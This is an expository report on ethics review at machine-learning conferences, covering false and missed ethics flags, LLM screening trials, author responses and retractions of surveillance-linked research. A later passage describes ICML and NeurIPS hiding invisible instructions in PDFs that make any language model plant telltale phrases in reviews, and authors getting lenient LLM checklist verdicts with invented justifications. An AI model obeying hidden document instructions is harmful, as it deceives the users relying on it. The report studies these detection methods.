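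Requiring reviewers to explain their ethics flags has not prevented false alarms at ACL Rolling Review. Alikhani and Prabhakaran report that for "a huge majority" of flagged papers, reviewers left the justification blank or entered phrases such as "None" or "No ethical concerns". Reviewers flagged many other papers only because they lacked an ethics section, which is optional. They also flagged papers just for using human annotators or working on a sensitive topic. How much false alarms matter depends on how rare real problems are and how much work each check takes.

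We can use these figures to roughly correct the estimate of 169. Suppose 35% of each committee's flags were false and fell on papers at random, so that the three papers flagged by both committees were all concerning. That leaves about 15 justified flags for one committee and 14 for the other. The estimate becomes 15 × 14 / 3, or 70 papers, and each committee found about a fifth of them. If we count only the flags that both experts would have upheld, each committee has about nine. The estimate then falls to 27 papers, and each committee found about a third of them.

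False alarms aren't always random, however. If two committees flag a harmless dataset because it contains hate speech, their shared mistake adds to the overlap and makes them look more perceptive than they are.

### Papers that almost nobody flags

Another bias makes coverage look better than it is. The fish calculation assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but some papers are much easier to recognise as concerning than others. Suppose 203 papers deserve a flag. Three are so blatant that both committees flag them, and each committee has a 10% chance of noticing any one of the other 200. Each would flag about 23 papers, and they would have about five in common: the three blatant ones and two others. The formula would give 23 × 23 / 5, or 106 papers, which is about half the true number, so it would put coverage at 22% instead of 11%.

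The experiment cannot show which bias was larger. A committee might flag anywhere from about a tenth to a third of the papers that deserve it, so even at the high end it misses most of them.

Disagreements within committees also suggest that reviewers miss many concerning papers. Although nearly every submission had at least three reviewers, only eight of the 9,122 papers in 2021 had a flag from more than one. If a second reviewer joins the first on 3% of flagged papers, each reviewer has only about a 3% chance of noticing a paper that deserves a flag, and a committee of three would catch about 9%. These estimates are probably too low, because reviewers who see that a colleague has raised a flag have little reason to add their own. But Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern at ICLR when they read the full review histories of 25 flagged papers. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers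 had raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters.

Reviewers can criticise a paper's ethics in the written review without flagging it, and Alikhani and Prabhakaran recommend this for straightforward problems with consent or copyright. The NeurIPS experiment compared only the flags, so it would have counted such a case as a miss even though the reviewer had noticed the problem.

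Other misses were clearer. Late in the 2021 review process, the NeurIPS organisers searched the submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and for papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. Both searches found papers that reviewers should have flagged but had not. For 2022 the organisers gave reviewers a list of withdrawn datasets and updated their guidelines. Even so, a search for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" again found papers with clear ethical issues that reviewers had missed. Neither year's report gives the number of papers found, so it is unclear how many the reviewers missed. Surveillance was also a familiar concern by then, and reviewers may do worse with less familiar dangers.

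*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined 48 papers from NeurIPS 2021 that used crowdsourcing, where researchers pay people online to do small tasks. Only nine mentioned review by an ethics board, and only eight mentioned consent. Some of the other projects may not have needed a board's approval, and some authors may have obtained it without saying so. But across the whole conference, reviewers flagged just 30 papers for concerns about responsible research practice, the category that covers ethics boards.

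### Why reviewers miss them

Conferences choose ordinary reviewers mainly for their technical knowledge. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that these reviewers may lack the expertise for ethics review, or may not want to spend time examining the code, data or models that come with a paper. Leaving these materials unexamined is a serious problem when the danger lies in the released model rather than the text.

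Reviewers also have to decide what counts as an ethical problem. ACL Rolling Review reserves ethics review for issues that pose "an increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of the field. This standard works well for spotting unusually reckless projects, but not harmful practices that most of the field shares. If tracking people in video is a routine task in computer vision, a reviewer who follows this standard has little reason to flag another paper on it.

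Better flagging would soon run into another limit, the number of experts available. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, another large conference, received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and had 17,886 reviewers but only 56 ethics reviewers. If each of the 56 read five papers and every flagged paper had two readers, they could handle 140 papers, or about 0.6% of submissions. On the same assumptions, the 641 ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2025 could have handled about 1,600 papers, or 7% of submissions. ICML may ask its ethics reviewers to read more papers or assign only one reviewer to each flagged paper, but it could not come close to the NeurIPS flag rate without overloading them.

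### Could software do the screening?

Bengio and colleagues recommended that future organisers search every submission automatically, early in the process, instead of relying on reviewers alone. Simple keyword searches are good at finding the name of a withdrawn dataset but will miss surveillance papers that call people "objects".

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can identify concerns without relying on exact words. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) reports a test of four open models on ethics statements, in which authors discuss the ethics of their own work. The models usually identified the same concerns as human annotators but tended to add others. Three of the four named concerns, such as user privacy, even when given a statement that there were none. Ethics statements are also limited to what authors chose to disclose.

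*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that let authors check their answers to the 15-question NeurIPS checklist before submitting. The questions covered the Code of Ethics and safeguards against misuse, among other topics. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4, which received each paper in full, or the first 15,000 words if it was very long. It handled 234 submissions, and over 70% of the authors who answered a later survey found it useful. Of the 52 who described problems with it, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 said it was too strict.

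Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors could get a more lenient assessment by having AI rewrite their justifications, even with invented details. This weakness matters less in their tool, which was meant to help honest authors and showed the results only to them. If a tool decided which papers experts examine, the same weakness would help authors who wanted to hide concerning work.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., 2026) compared AI-written reviews with human ones for 50 ICLR submissions and 31 *Nature Communications* papers. OpenAI's GPT-5 raised 46% of the human reviewers' essential concerns but only 12% of their minor ones. On the ICLR papers, it found about half of all the weaknesses that human reviewers had found, while a typical human found about a quarter of those found by the others. This was partly because GPT-5 raised more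 concerns, typically 36 per review compared with 11 in a human review. With the number of concerns held equal, GPT-5 did about as well as the humans. An ethics screener that worked in the same way would catch more problems but also raise many more false alarms.

None of these three experiments asked a model to choose which submissions should go to ethics reviewers, and all three used models that developers have since improved on. A newer model would probably misread fewer statements, but someone would still have to decide what deserves a flag, and the experts disagreed about that in a quarter of cases.

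Many reviewers already use language models. Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers after ICML 2026 and found that 91.5% of those allowed to use a model had done so, as had 22.5% of those forbidden to. Two-thirds of the reviewers who used a model did so to help understand the paper. A model may point out a danger that a tired reviewer would have missed, but reviewers who rely on similar summaries of a paper may all overlook the same thing.

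NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 in which each reviewer could use an approved model for some papers but not for others. Comparing ethics flags between the two sets of papers would show whether the model changed how often reviewers raised concerns, but not whether they flagged the right papers. To measure how many ethical problems reviewers catch, organisers could plant some in submissions, so that they know what there is to find. Kim and colleagues cite a similar, earlier experiment at a machine learning conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted.

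## Do ethics flags and conference rules change the research?

Authors who resubmit a flagged paper usually change only the text, or nothing at all. Nishi and colleagues compared flagged papers that ICLR had not accepted with later versions of the same work. In 83% of cases the authors had ignored the ethical concern or changed only how they wrote about it. Conferences could require more, but they rarely reject a paper on ethical grounds. They can be much stricter about other rules. In 2026 ICML rejected 497 papers because of how some of their authors had reviewed other people's work.

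### Tracing flagged papers after rejection

NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper only if its authors agree, so Nishi's team relied on ICLR's public records. Of ICLR's 2,498 flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team looked for later versions of these in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of academic work. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of co-authors between submissions, so the team searched by more than title and found 6,618 candidates. They ranked these by similarity, kept the best 601 matches and read each pair, which left 446 that were clearly the same project.

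For each pair, the researchers located the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted the research as changed only if the authors had altered their methods (data, models, evaluations or experimental design) or their procedures (such as consent, oversight or data access). If the authors had only added a paragraph about possible harms or toned down a claim, the researchers classed the change as "mainly rhetorical".

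| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In the last three groups (76 papers, or 17% of the total), authors took steps such as removing identifying details from a dataset, obtaining consent, adding a safety evaluation or restricting a release.

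Flags may have caused fewer than 76 of these changes, because researchers also revise their work between submissions for other reasons. The team did not check how often researchers whose papers were not flagged also add safety evaluations or remove names from their data. Four people did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but the paper does not report how often they agreed.

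However, many flags are mistaken, and authors are right to ignore those. If the same share of flags was correct at ICLR as at NeurIPS in 2021 (39–65%), only about 174 to 290 of the 446 papers had a real problem. If all 76 research changes were among those papers, authors addressed 26% to 44% of the real problems, which is still a minority but well above the 17% of all 446 papers that changed their research.

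Sometimes the reviewer also wanted only a change of wording. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021. Two-thirds of the reviews recommended adding material to the paper, often just more discussion of the ethical issue, and only 6% recommended removing anything. Authors at ICLR who added such discussion in response to a review would have been in the "mainly rhetorical" group.

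Nishi and colleagues could not detect whether a flag led authors to abandon a project, which would be its strongest effect. They found later versions of only 24% of the 1,857 papers. Some of the other 1,411 may have been abandoned for that reason, and others may still be in progress or have changed too much to recognise. Bengio and colleagues report that authors withdrew 29% of flagged submissions from NeurIPS in 2021, compared with 20% of all submissions, so a flag may discourage some authors. But authors often withdraw a paper from one conference to submit it to another.

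The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors had more reason to do what reviewers asked. It covers only one conference, ICLR. Nishi and colleagues expect the same pattern at NeurIPS and ICML, though perhaps at a different rate, because review works in much the same way there.

### Promises made during review

To find out why authors change so little, the team read the full review histories of 25 papers. They picked 11 where the research seemed to have changed, eight where it hadn't, and six where the authors already followed the relevant practice. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but left those concessions out of the next version. Several treated the criticism as a dispute about their discipline's conventions.

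Liu and colleagues found that authors at NeurIPS were just as agreeable. Authors answered 56 of the 96 public ethics reviews, and every answer accepted at least some of the suggestions. Most of these papers were later accepted. Across all 452 ethics reviews that year, including those of rejected papers, authors answered only 31%. They had already seen their scores when the ethics reviews arrived, so those with no real chance of acceptance had little reason to respond.

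After a rejection, the paper goes to new reviewers. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that a committee notices between a tenth and a third of the papers that deserve a flag. At that rate, authors who change nothing have roughly a 67–90% chance of not being flagged again. The true chance is probably somewhat lower, because a problem that one reviewer has spotted is likely to be easier than average to spot.

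The team invited 25 authors to an interview and three accepted, too few to generalize from. One thought that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another accepted several of the reviewers' points and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling, but still saw the central criticism as a matter of presentation. The third compared review to a coin flip, and had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

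Nishi and colleagues propose that a paper's ethics flags carry over when it is submitted to another conference. Authors would confidentially disclose any earlier flag and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the concern, without telling the ordinary reviewers where the paper had been submitted before or what scores it got. NeurIPS currently tells reviewers not to seek out a resubmitted paper's earlier reviews, because they might reveal the authors' identity.

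Mistaken flags would carry over from one conference to the next too, so the proposal would work best if the first conference had already dismissed the obvious false alarms. It also depends on authors disclosing flags honestly. A conference could check ICLR's public records for anything authors had left out, but most papers rejected from NeurIPS and ICML have no public record.

At ACL Rolling Review, language researchers receive their reviews before deciding which conference to send the paper and its reviews to. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) describe what happened to papers that went through a full ethics review before that year's main conference. Authors sent ACL 19 of the 24 papers with minor issues, but only seven of the 26 with major ones. (Elsewhere, the report gives 27 instead of 26.) ACL accepted three of the seven and rejected four. The ethics committee recommended rejecting four other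 papers. Authors sent one of these to ACL, which rejected it.

Researchers whose papers had serious ethical problems may have held them back to fix them, or submitted them elsewhere. The ethics chairs had little way of knowing. They recommended that the conference tell future chairs which papers it accepts.

Nishi and colleagues also suggest an ethics check before authors collect data or run experiments, when plans are still easy to change. That would resemble Stanford's grant panel more than a conference review. A conference would have to persuade people to submit plans for papers they might never write, and find enough ethics reviewers to read them.

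### Rejecting a paper on ethical grounds

NeurIPS has had the power to reject papers on ethical grounds since 2020. *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* quotes that year's call, which warned that a submission might be rejected for ethical reasons "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". According to the organisers' account, which Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) reproduces, ethics reviewers examined 13 papers that had strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four because of ethical considerations and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset. (Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021, which is hard to square with either the call or the organisers' figures.)

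The following year NeurIPS rejected only one of the 265 flagged papers in its main track on ethical grounds. It accepted eight others on condition that the authors make specific changes, and all eight eventually got in. The datasets track rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons.

Liu and colleagues note that only conditionally accepted papers were checked to see whether authors had followed the ethics reviewers' advice. All eight authors complied when publication depended on it, while at ICLR, where it didn't, 17% changed their research. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the eight papers were already good enough to accept and their conditions could be met in a few weeks. The chairs rejected the ninth paper because its authors could not realistically have made the required changes in time. Conditional acceptance is probably a good way to get a dataset replaced or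 a release restricted, but of little use when the problem is the project's basic idea.

### The case for educating authors

The low number of rejections was deliberate. Bengio and colleagues called ethics reviews "educational, not prohibitive" and wrote that they wanted to prompt reflection. In 2020 the organisers sent ethics reviewers only the technically strong papers. In 2021 they sent every flagged paper, even those with no chance of acceptance, so that authors could use the advice in future versions.

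Conferences have good reasons for this restraint. Ethics reviewers often disagree about whether a paper has a problem, so a stricter conference would sometimes punish authors because of which reviewer they were assigned. Standards also vary between countries. Luccioni and colleagues did not require review by an ethics board in 2022 because researchers in some places have little access to one. And some problems are common to a whole field. One ethics reviewer defended a paper that used two questionable image datasets by arguing that many other researchers used them too and that a single team shouldn't take the blame.

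Punishment could also make authors less candid. NeurIPS says reviewers should generally reward authors for being open about the possible harms of their work. If admitting a risk could get a paper rejected, many authors would stop admitting risks, and reviewers would have even less information.

Nishi's results are the closest thing to a test of the educational approach, because they cover the authors the 2021 chairs hoped to reach, those with a rejected paper and advice on how to improve it. About one in six changed the research. Another third changed the text, which the chairs would presumably count as a partial success, since they wanted authors to reflect. Ethics review may also have effects that can't be found by comparing two versions of a paper. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford all cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for setting up their own reviews.

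Still, Bengio and colleagues tied their approach to an "early stage of adoption", and the approach has hardly changed five years later. In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS still describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. It reserves rejection for gross violations of its code, and it has invited researchers whose papers were rejected on these grounds to revise and resubmit them.

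### From impact statements to a code of ethics

Conferences have also tried to get authors to examine their own work. NeurIPS began in 2020 by requiring broader impact statements. In a survey for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), more than 75% of respondents who had submitted a paper believed the conference did not consider the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them.

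NeurIPS made the statement optional in 2021 and introduced a checklist that covered societal impact and other matters, such as reproducibility. Liu and colleagues found that only 32.9% of that year's papers discussed societal impact. They examined 231 of these discussions closely. Authors proposed a way to reduce the harm in 11% of them and had carried one out in 2%, or five papers. Some wrote that misuse was beyond their control, or that whoever applied the method was responsible for being careful.

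Checklists require less of authors than a statement does, and they are easy to fill in without much thought. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists from EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology that published them for all accepted papers. In the main track, 53% of authors did not report discussing any potential risks of their work. Authors were supposed to justify certain "no" answers, but 45% of these justifications were blank or had ten words or fewer. A short justification can be adequate, such as "we release no data", and many papers on grammar or translation carry little risk. But *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) also criticises the NeurIPS checklist for making ethics look like bureaucracy.

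NeurIPS then turned its guidelines into a Code of Ethics, which it adopted in April 2023, according to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). Under the code, the conference can revoke a paper's publication, report its authors to their institutions and share their names with other conferences. In much of the code, however, NeurIPS asks authors only to "consider" or "communicate" a risk, and it is hard to prove that an author failed to consider one.

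### A rule that is easy to check

In 2026, ICML showed how severely a conference can punish reviewers when it has proof that they broke its rules. It split its reviewers between two policies, one that banned language models and one that allowed them for limited purposes. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy was assigned to the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) explains how the organisers caught reviewers who broke the ban.

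For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both in its review. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form, the two phrases would usually appear in the review. The odds of picking any particular pair were below one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only commenting on it.

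The organisers caught 506 reviewers. ICML expects submissions to supply a reviewer, and 398 of those caught were reviewing on behalf of a paper of their own. The conference rejected the 497 papers involved, about 2% of all submissions, including papers with co-authors who had done nothing wrong. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of one or more wrongful matches among all the reviews under the ban at 0.0001, whereas a third or more of ethics flags are false alarms.

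The method missed many offenders. It catches only people careless enough to paste in a chatbot's answer, and it became known early. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted breaking it. If half of ICML's reviewers had been under the ban, that rate would come to about 2,000 people, four times the number caught. Even under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted to a use it did not allow.

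ICML's check missed many violations, as ethics flags do, but almost everyone it caught had broken the rule, and ICML was willing to punish hundreds of people. This suggests that conferences tolerate ethical problems mainly because they cannot be sure who is in the wrong, rather than because they lack power over authors or fear upsetting them. The ICML reviewers who were punished had broken a specific ban they had agreed to, whereas an author whose method might help a police force track protesters has usually broken no rule, and any harm has yet to happen.

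Conferences may also care more about reviewing than about misuse, because bad reviews hurt them directly. Kim and colleagues found that the choice of policy had almost no effect on which papers ICML accepted or how reviewers scored them. So many people broke the rules on both sides that the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the banned behaviour was distorting decisions. Agarwal and colleagues defended the rejections as a matter of trust and did not claim that the reviews were bad. ICLR used its code of ethics against reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references, and threatened to reject those reviewers' papers.

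Other conferences have copied the approach, with less certain results. NeurIPS (2026) required people to write their own submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, and used detection software to enforce the rule. It rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the track, and said it would reject another 123 unless their authors produced evidence such as earlier drafts. NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, to catch reviews written by AI. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, found such an instruction, assumed that the authors had planted it to cheat, and initially rejected their paper. He reversed his decision after finding a similar instruction in a second paper. Auer objected that the trap treated reviewers as suspects.

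Some ethical rules, such as the one at NeurIPS against using withdrawn datasets, are nearly as easy to check as ICML's ban. A conference could also require anyone who collects a new set of face images to submit the consent forms as evidence. But these rules govern how authors do their research. None of them would stop a well-documented paper built on properly collected data, even if a security contractor later used it against protesters.

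### Excluding authors by affiliation

A conference could screen authors' employers instead of their papers. NeurIPS briefly appeared to do this in March 2026, though to comply with American law rather than for ethical reasons. Its handbook, released on 23 March, tied submissions to US sanctions and linked to a government search tool. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) names Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision among the companies affected. The last three are known for face recognition or surveillance cameras, so some critics of surveillance might have welcomed the result.

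Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting to and reviewing for NeurIPS. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reports that the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to attend. Researchers elsewhere also objected. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to a sanctioned institution, refused to review for the conference.

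NeurIPS (2026) apologised on 27 March, explaining that the tool covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow and blaming a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers. It replaced the link and clarified the policy, but as an American organisation it must still obey the sanctions that apply to it.

An affiliation is even easier to check than a hidden phrase, but it reveals little about a particular project. The broader list would have barred a Huawei paper on compressing images and allowed a paper on tracking crowds from any company the US government had not listed. Unlike ICML's reviewers, authors had not agreed to any rule in advance, and many saw the list as one government's foreign policy. A conference that runs on volunteers can't easily keep a rule if many of them refuse to work under it.

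### Research that doesn't need a conference

Even a strict conference controls only what it publishes. Researchers commonly post a preprint, a public version of a paper that has not been through review, before or while a conference considers it. NeurIPS allows this and tells reviewers not to search for preprints. By the time a reviewer raises a flag, people may already have read the method and downloaded the code. If NeurIPS then rejects the paper, the authors miss out on a publication credit and a chance to present their work, but a contractor can still use what they posted.

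Conferences have the least influence over the developers of the most capable systems. Researchers accept a conference's rules because they want the prestige of publishing there, which matters a great deal to a doctoral student looking for a job. A company releasing a model may not want that prestige. It can publish the weights with a blog post or its own technical report, so no conference reviewer has the chance to flag the work for ethical concerns.

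Readers of an accepted paper may not learn that it was flagged, either. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged submissions, and it lets authors decide whether to publish their ethics reviews. ICLR is more open, but it also keeps rejected papers public, even when reviewers had ethical concerns about them.

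## Can harmful work be withdrawn after publication?

Journals sometimes retract papers after ethical complaints, usually because the authors cannot show that the people they studied gave consent. They rarely do so because others might misuse the results. Retraction can also take years. Yves Moreau, a Belgian computational biologist, has reported about 100 papers to publishers, most of them using DNA or face images from Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities in China. He has obtained 40 retractions so far, according to his *short biography*.

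### How a complaint becomes a retraction

Anyone can write to a journal about a paper it has published. An editor, often with help from the publisher's research integrity staff, then asks the authors for an explanation and may contact their university or ethics committee. The editor and publisher can leave the paper alone, correct it, add an expression of concern to warn readers of an unresolved doubt, or retract it. Journals normally keep a retracted paper online and mark it as retracted.

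Many publishers follow guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an industry body. COPE (2020) told editors to consider retraction for unreliable findings, plagiarism, duplicate publication, unauthorised use of data, serious legal problems and unethical research. It has since added grounds such as unverifiable authorship, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

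These grounds concern what the authors did. If a team collects photographs properly and publishes a method for telling ethnicity from faces, an editor has little reason to retract the paper, even if a police force later uses the method to identify members of a persecuted minority. Researchers who object to a paper's purpose can try to stop it before publication, as the signatories of a 2020 open letter did with a paper on predicting criminality.

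Retraction typically comes about 2.4 years after publication, according to *NASEM Urges Academic Journals to Correct Errors Faster*, a Chinese news article (Wen, 2026). Nobody knows how much of that time journals spend investigating, because they seldom disclose when they learned of a problem. In a November 2026 report, a committee of the US National Academies recommended that journals disclose this date. The committee also wanted editors to finish most reviews of a single paper within 12 weeks, and to look for problems themselves instead of waiting for complaints. COPE asks for prompt action but sets no deadline.

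### Yves Moreau's campaign

Moreau's team at KU Leuven develops AI for genetics and drug discovery. In 2016 he learned that authorities in Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, were taking people's DNA as part of passport registration. Nature's *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* (2024) describes how he searched the academic literature and found dozens of papers on the DNA of Uyghurs and other minorities. He also found papers on telling people's ethnicity from their faces. Journalists have since reported that authorities in Xinjiang used face recognition cameras to identify Uyghurs.

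Moreau analysed 529 Chinese papers from 2011 to 2018 and found that one in five concerned Uyghurs and one in six concerned Tibetans. Uyghurs make up about 1% of China's population and Tibetans about 0.5%, according to an interview quoted in *Yves Moreau receives honorary doctorate from UCLouvain*, a press coverage page on his website.

By January 2024, Moreau and a few others had reported 96 papers to publishers. Of these, 60% had at least one co-author from the police or another law-enforcement body. Publishers had retracted 12 papers and closed seven cases without action. They were still investigating 74, and 47 of those carried no warning to readers.

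The Norwegian news site Khrono, which Moreau quotes, later counted 102 reported papers. Publishers had retracted 33, closed seven cases and were still investigating 62. Of those 62, 24 had an expression of concern. If all 40 retractions in Moreau's biography come from these 102 papers, about 60% of the papers have not been retracted.

Some complaints succeeded within months, while others took years:

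| Research | Complaint | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan DNA, *PLOS ONE* | October 2022 | Retracted January 2023 | 3 months |
| Health of Uyghur residents, *BMC Public Health* | April 2023 | Retracted August 2023 | 4 months |
| DNA from four Xinjiang groups, *Scientific Reports* | 2022 | Retracted June 2024 | About 2 years |
| Uyghur DNA, *Forensic Sciences Research* | Late 2023 | Retracted November 2025 | About 2 years |
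| 18 papers, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* | March 2021 | Retracted February 2024 | 35 months |
| Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces, a Wiley journal | 2019 or earlier | Undecided in January 2024 | At least 4 years |

The 18 retractions took almost three years. The National Academies recommend 12 weeks, although that target is for complaints about a single paper.

### Why consent forms decide the outcome

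The publisher Wiley retracted the 18 papers because of problems with their paperwork. In its *Retraction* (2024) of one, a study of Tibetans, the journal explains that the consent documents were inconsistent with the research, were too vague to settle the matter, and gave no permission to share the data publicly. Frontiers retracted a Xinjiang study (*Retraction*, 2024) after the responsible ethics committee could not confirm that it had approved the work.

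Even doubt about whether a study needed approval can be enough for a retraction. The researchers had written in the *Forensic Sciences Research* paper that Danish law did not require it. *Retraction of: Sequencing of Human Identification Markers in an Uyghur Population* (2025) explains that the publisher consulted their institution and the local ethics committee, still could not tell whether this was true, and retracted the paper because of the uncertainty.

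By the same logic, a paper can stay published if its paperwork is in order. The publisher MDPI kept seven papers in its journal *Genes* because the authors sent documents that their review boards confirmed. One of the papers had several authors who worked for an academy that belongs to China's Ministry of Justice. Moreau took the decisions to COPE, which told *Nature* that it reviews only how a journal follows up a complaint, not the editorial decision.

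Wiley refused to consider misuse when Moreau and others complained about a paper on algorithms trained to distinguish Uyghur faces from Korean and Tibetan ones. The algorithms were trained on photographs of students at a Chinese university, and Wiley concluded in 2019 that the students had consented. It acknowledged the persecution of Uyghurs but replied that the article was "about a specific technology, and not an application of that technology".

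Curtin University in Australia, which one author had listed as an affiliation, asked Wiley in 2021 to retract the paper because the university had not approved the work. Wiley removed the university's name instead. Moreau later sent Wiley a master's thesis suggesting that the team had collected the data at least two years earlier than the paper indicated, which cast doubt on when the students had consented. In January 2024 Wiley said it would decide shortly.

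IEEE, a large publisher of engineering and AI research, had no policy on consent until September 2020. It declined to apply the new policy to two older papers on databases of minority faces and issued expressions of concern about them instead. It retracted a third paper, but did so because the underlying data were not accessible.

Consent forms are weak evidence where people are afraid to refuse. Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist who spent 15 months in detention, told Nature that he had signed forms saying he gave blood samples freely. "How don't we sign it?" he asked. "We are prisoners." David Curtis, a geneticist in London, resigned as editor of another Wiley journal in 2021 because he doubted the consent claims in papers from China and felt he could no longer judge them impartially. Rejecting every paper that relies on Chinese consent forms would also exclude much harmless medical research.

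### How authors responded

Many authors objected to the retractions. Dennis McNevin, a forensic geneticist in Australia, co-authored the *Scientific Reports* paper on DNA from 1,842 people in Xinjiang. McNevin says he has no evidence that anyone was coerced. But when he asked how the team had collected the samples, his co-author Atif Adnan emailed that a police officer had been present. Adnan later denied this to *Nature* and said he did not know why he had written it.

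The journal's publisher, Springer Nature, had already removed the participants' individual genetic data, which the authors had added at an editor's request. It did not follow up on the concern about police until Nature's editorially independent news team asked about it. Five months after Nature's article, the editors retracted the paper because an officer may have been present (*Retraction Note*, 2024). McNevin and Adnan disagreed with the decision. Adnan also told Nature that the ethical and political complexities of collecting samples "fall outside my purview".

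Some authors do accept a retraction. The Intercept (2021) reports that three authors of a *Human Genetics* paper, including both lead authors, agreed to withdraw it after Moreau pressed publishers for two years.

### Why so much depended on one person

Veltman (2025), who was on the editorial board of *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, admits in *Ethics in editorship* that none of the board's 25 geneticists noticed anything wrong with the 18 papers. The journal's listed scope did not include forensic genetics. Radio Free Asia's *Researcher concerned about ‘unethical’ Chinese police and Uyghur DNA research* reports that eight board members resigned over the slow response to Moreau's complaint. Veltman stayed on to press for an investigation, but says the publisher told the board very little.

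Moreau could spot clues that a reviewer reading a single manuscript would probably miss. In the *PLOS ONE* paper, he noticed that the team had blotted blood onto reference cards, a method that police forces favour. He also recognised Adnan's name from papers he had already reported. Spotting such clues takes a lot of reading, which journals do not ask their editors or reviewers to do.

Moreau's record supports the view that scientists can recognise dangerous work in neighbouring fields. Khrono counted 40 cases that publishers had settled, and 33 of them ended in retraction, although publishers may have settled the clearest cases first. But Moreau is one volunteer, and in 2024 he told Nature that he had found hundreds more papers he had yet to challenge. If that means only 200, he has reported about a third of the papers that worry him, and his 40 retractions amount to about 13% of them.

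Advocacy groups can also file complaints. The Uyghur Human Rights Project (UHRP) brought the one against the *BMC Public Health* paper, whose authors had recruited participants without proper ethical approval. UHRP's *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal* points out that Springer Nature had reviewed earlier Uyghur studies only after outsiders complained. More volunteers would produce more complaints, but publishers already had 62 of Moreau's waiting for a decision.

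### Datasets that people keep using

The owner of a dataset can withdraw it much faster than a journal can retract a paper. LAION, for example, took down LAION-5B within a day or so of learning that it contained abuse images. But people who have already downloaded a dataset can keep using it and pass on altered versions.

In 2021, Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined about 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people: DukeMTMC, surveillance video from Duke University's campus; MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs; and Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used test for face recognition. Researchers kept using copies and derivatives of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after their creators withdrew them.

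The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises press coverage of the study and reports that hundreds of papers relied on such data. During the pandemic, some people added masks to the faces to train software to recognise masked people. A derivative like this may have a new name, so a researcher who downloads it might not know that the original is gone.

Bengio and colleagues found withdrawn datasets in NeurIPS submissions in 2021, including DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images, which MIT had taken down. The following year, reviewers received a list of such datasets. Luccioni and colleagues explain that the list was meant for authors too, so authors now have less excuse for not knowing which datasets have been withdrawn.

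Retracted papers also remain in use. A 2026 news digest from Retraction Watch reports that just over 400 US patents cite them. This count is only a rough sign of continued use, because some inventors may have cited a paper before its retraction.

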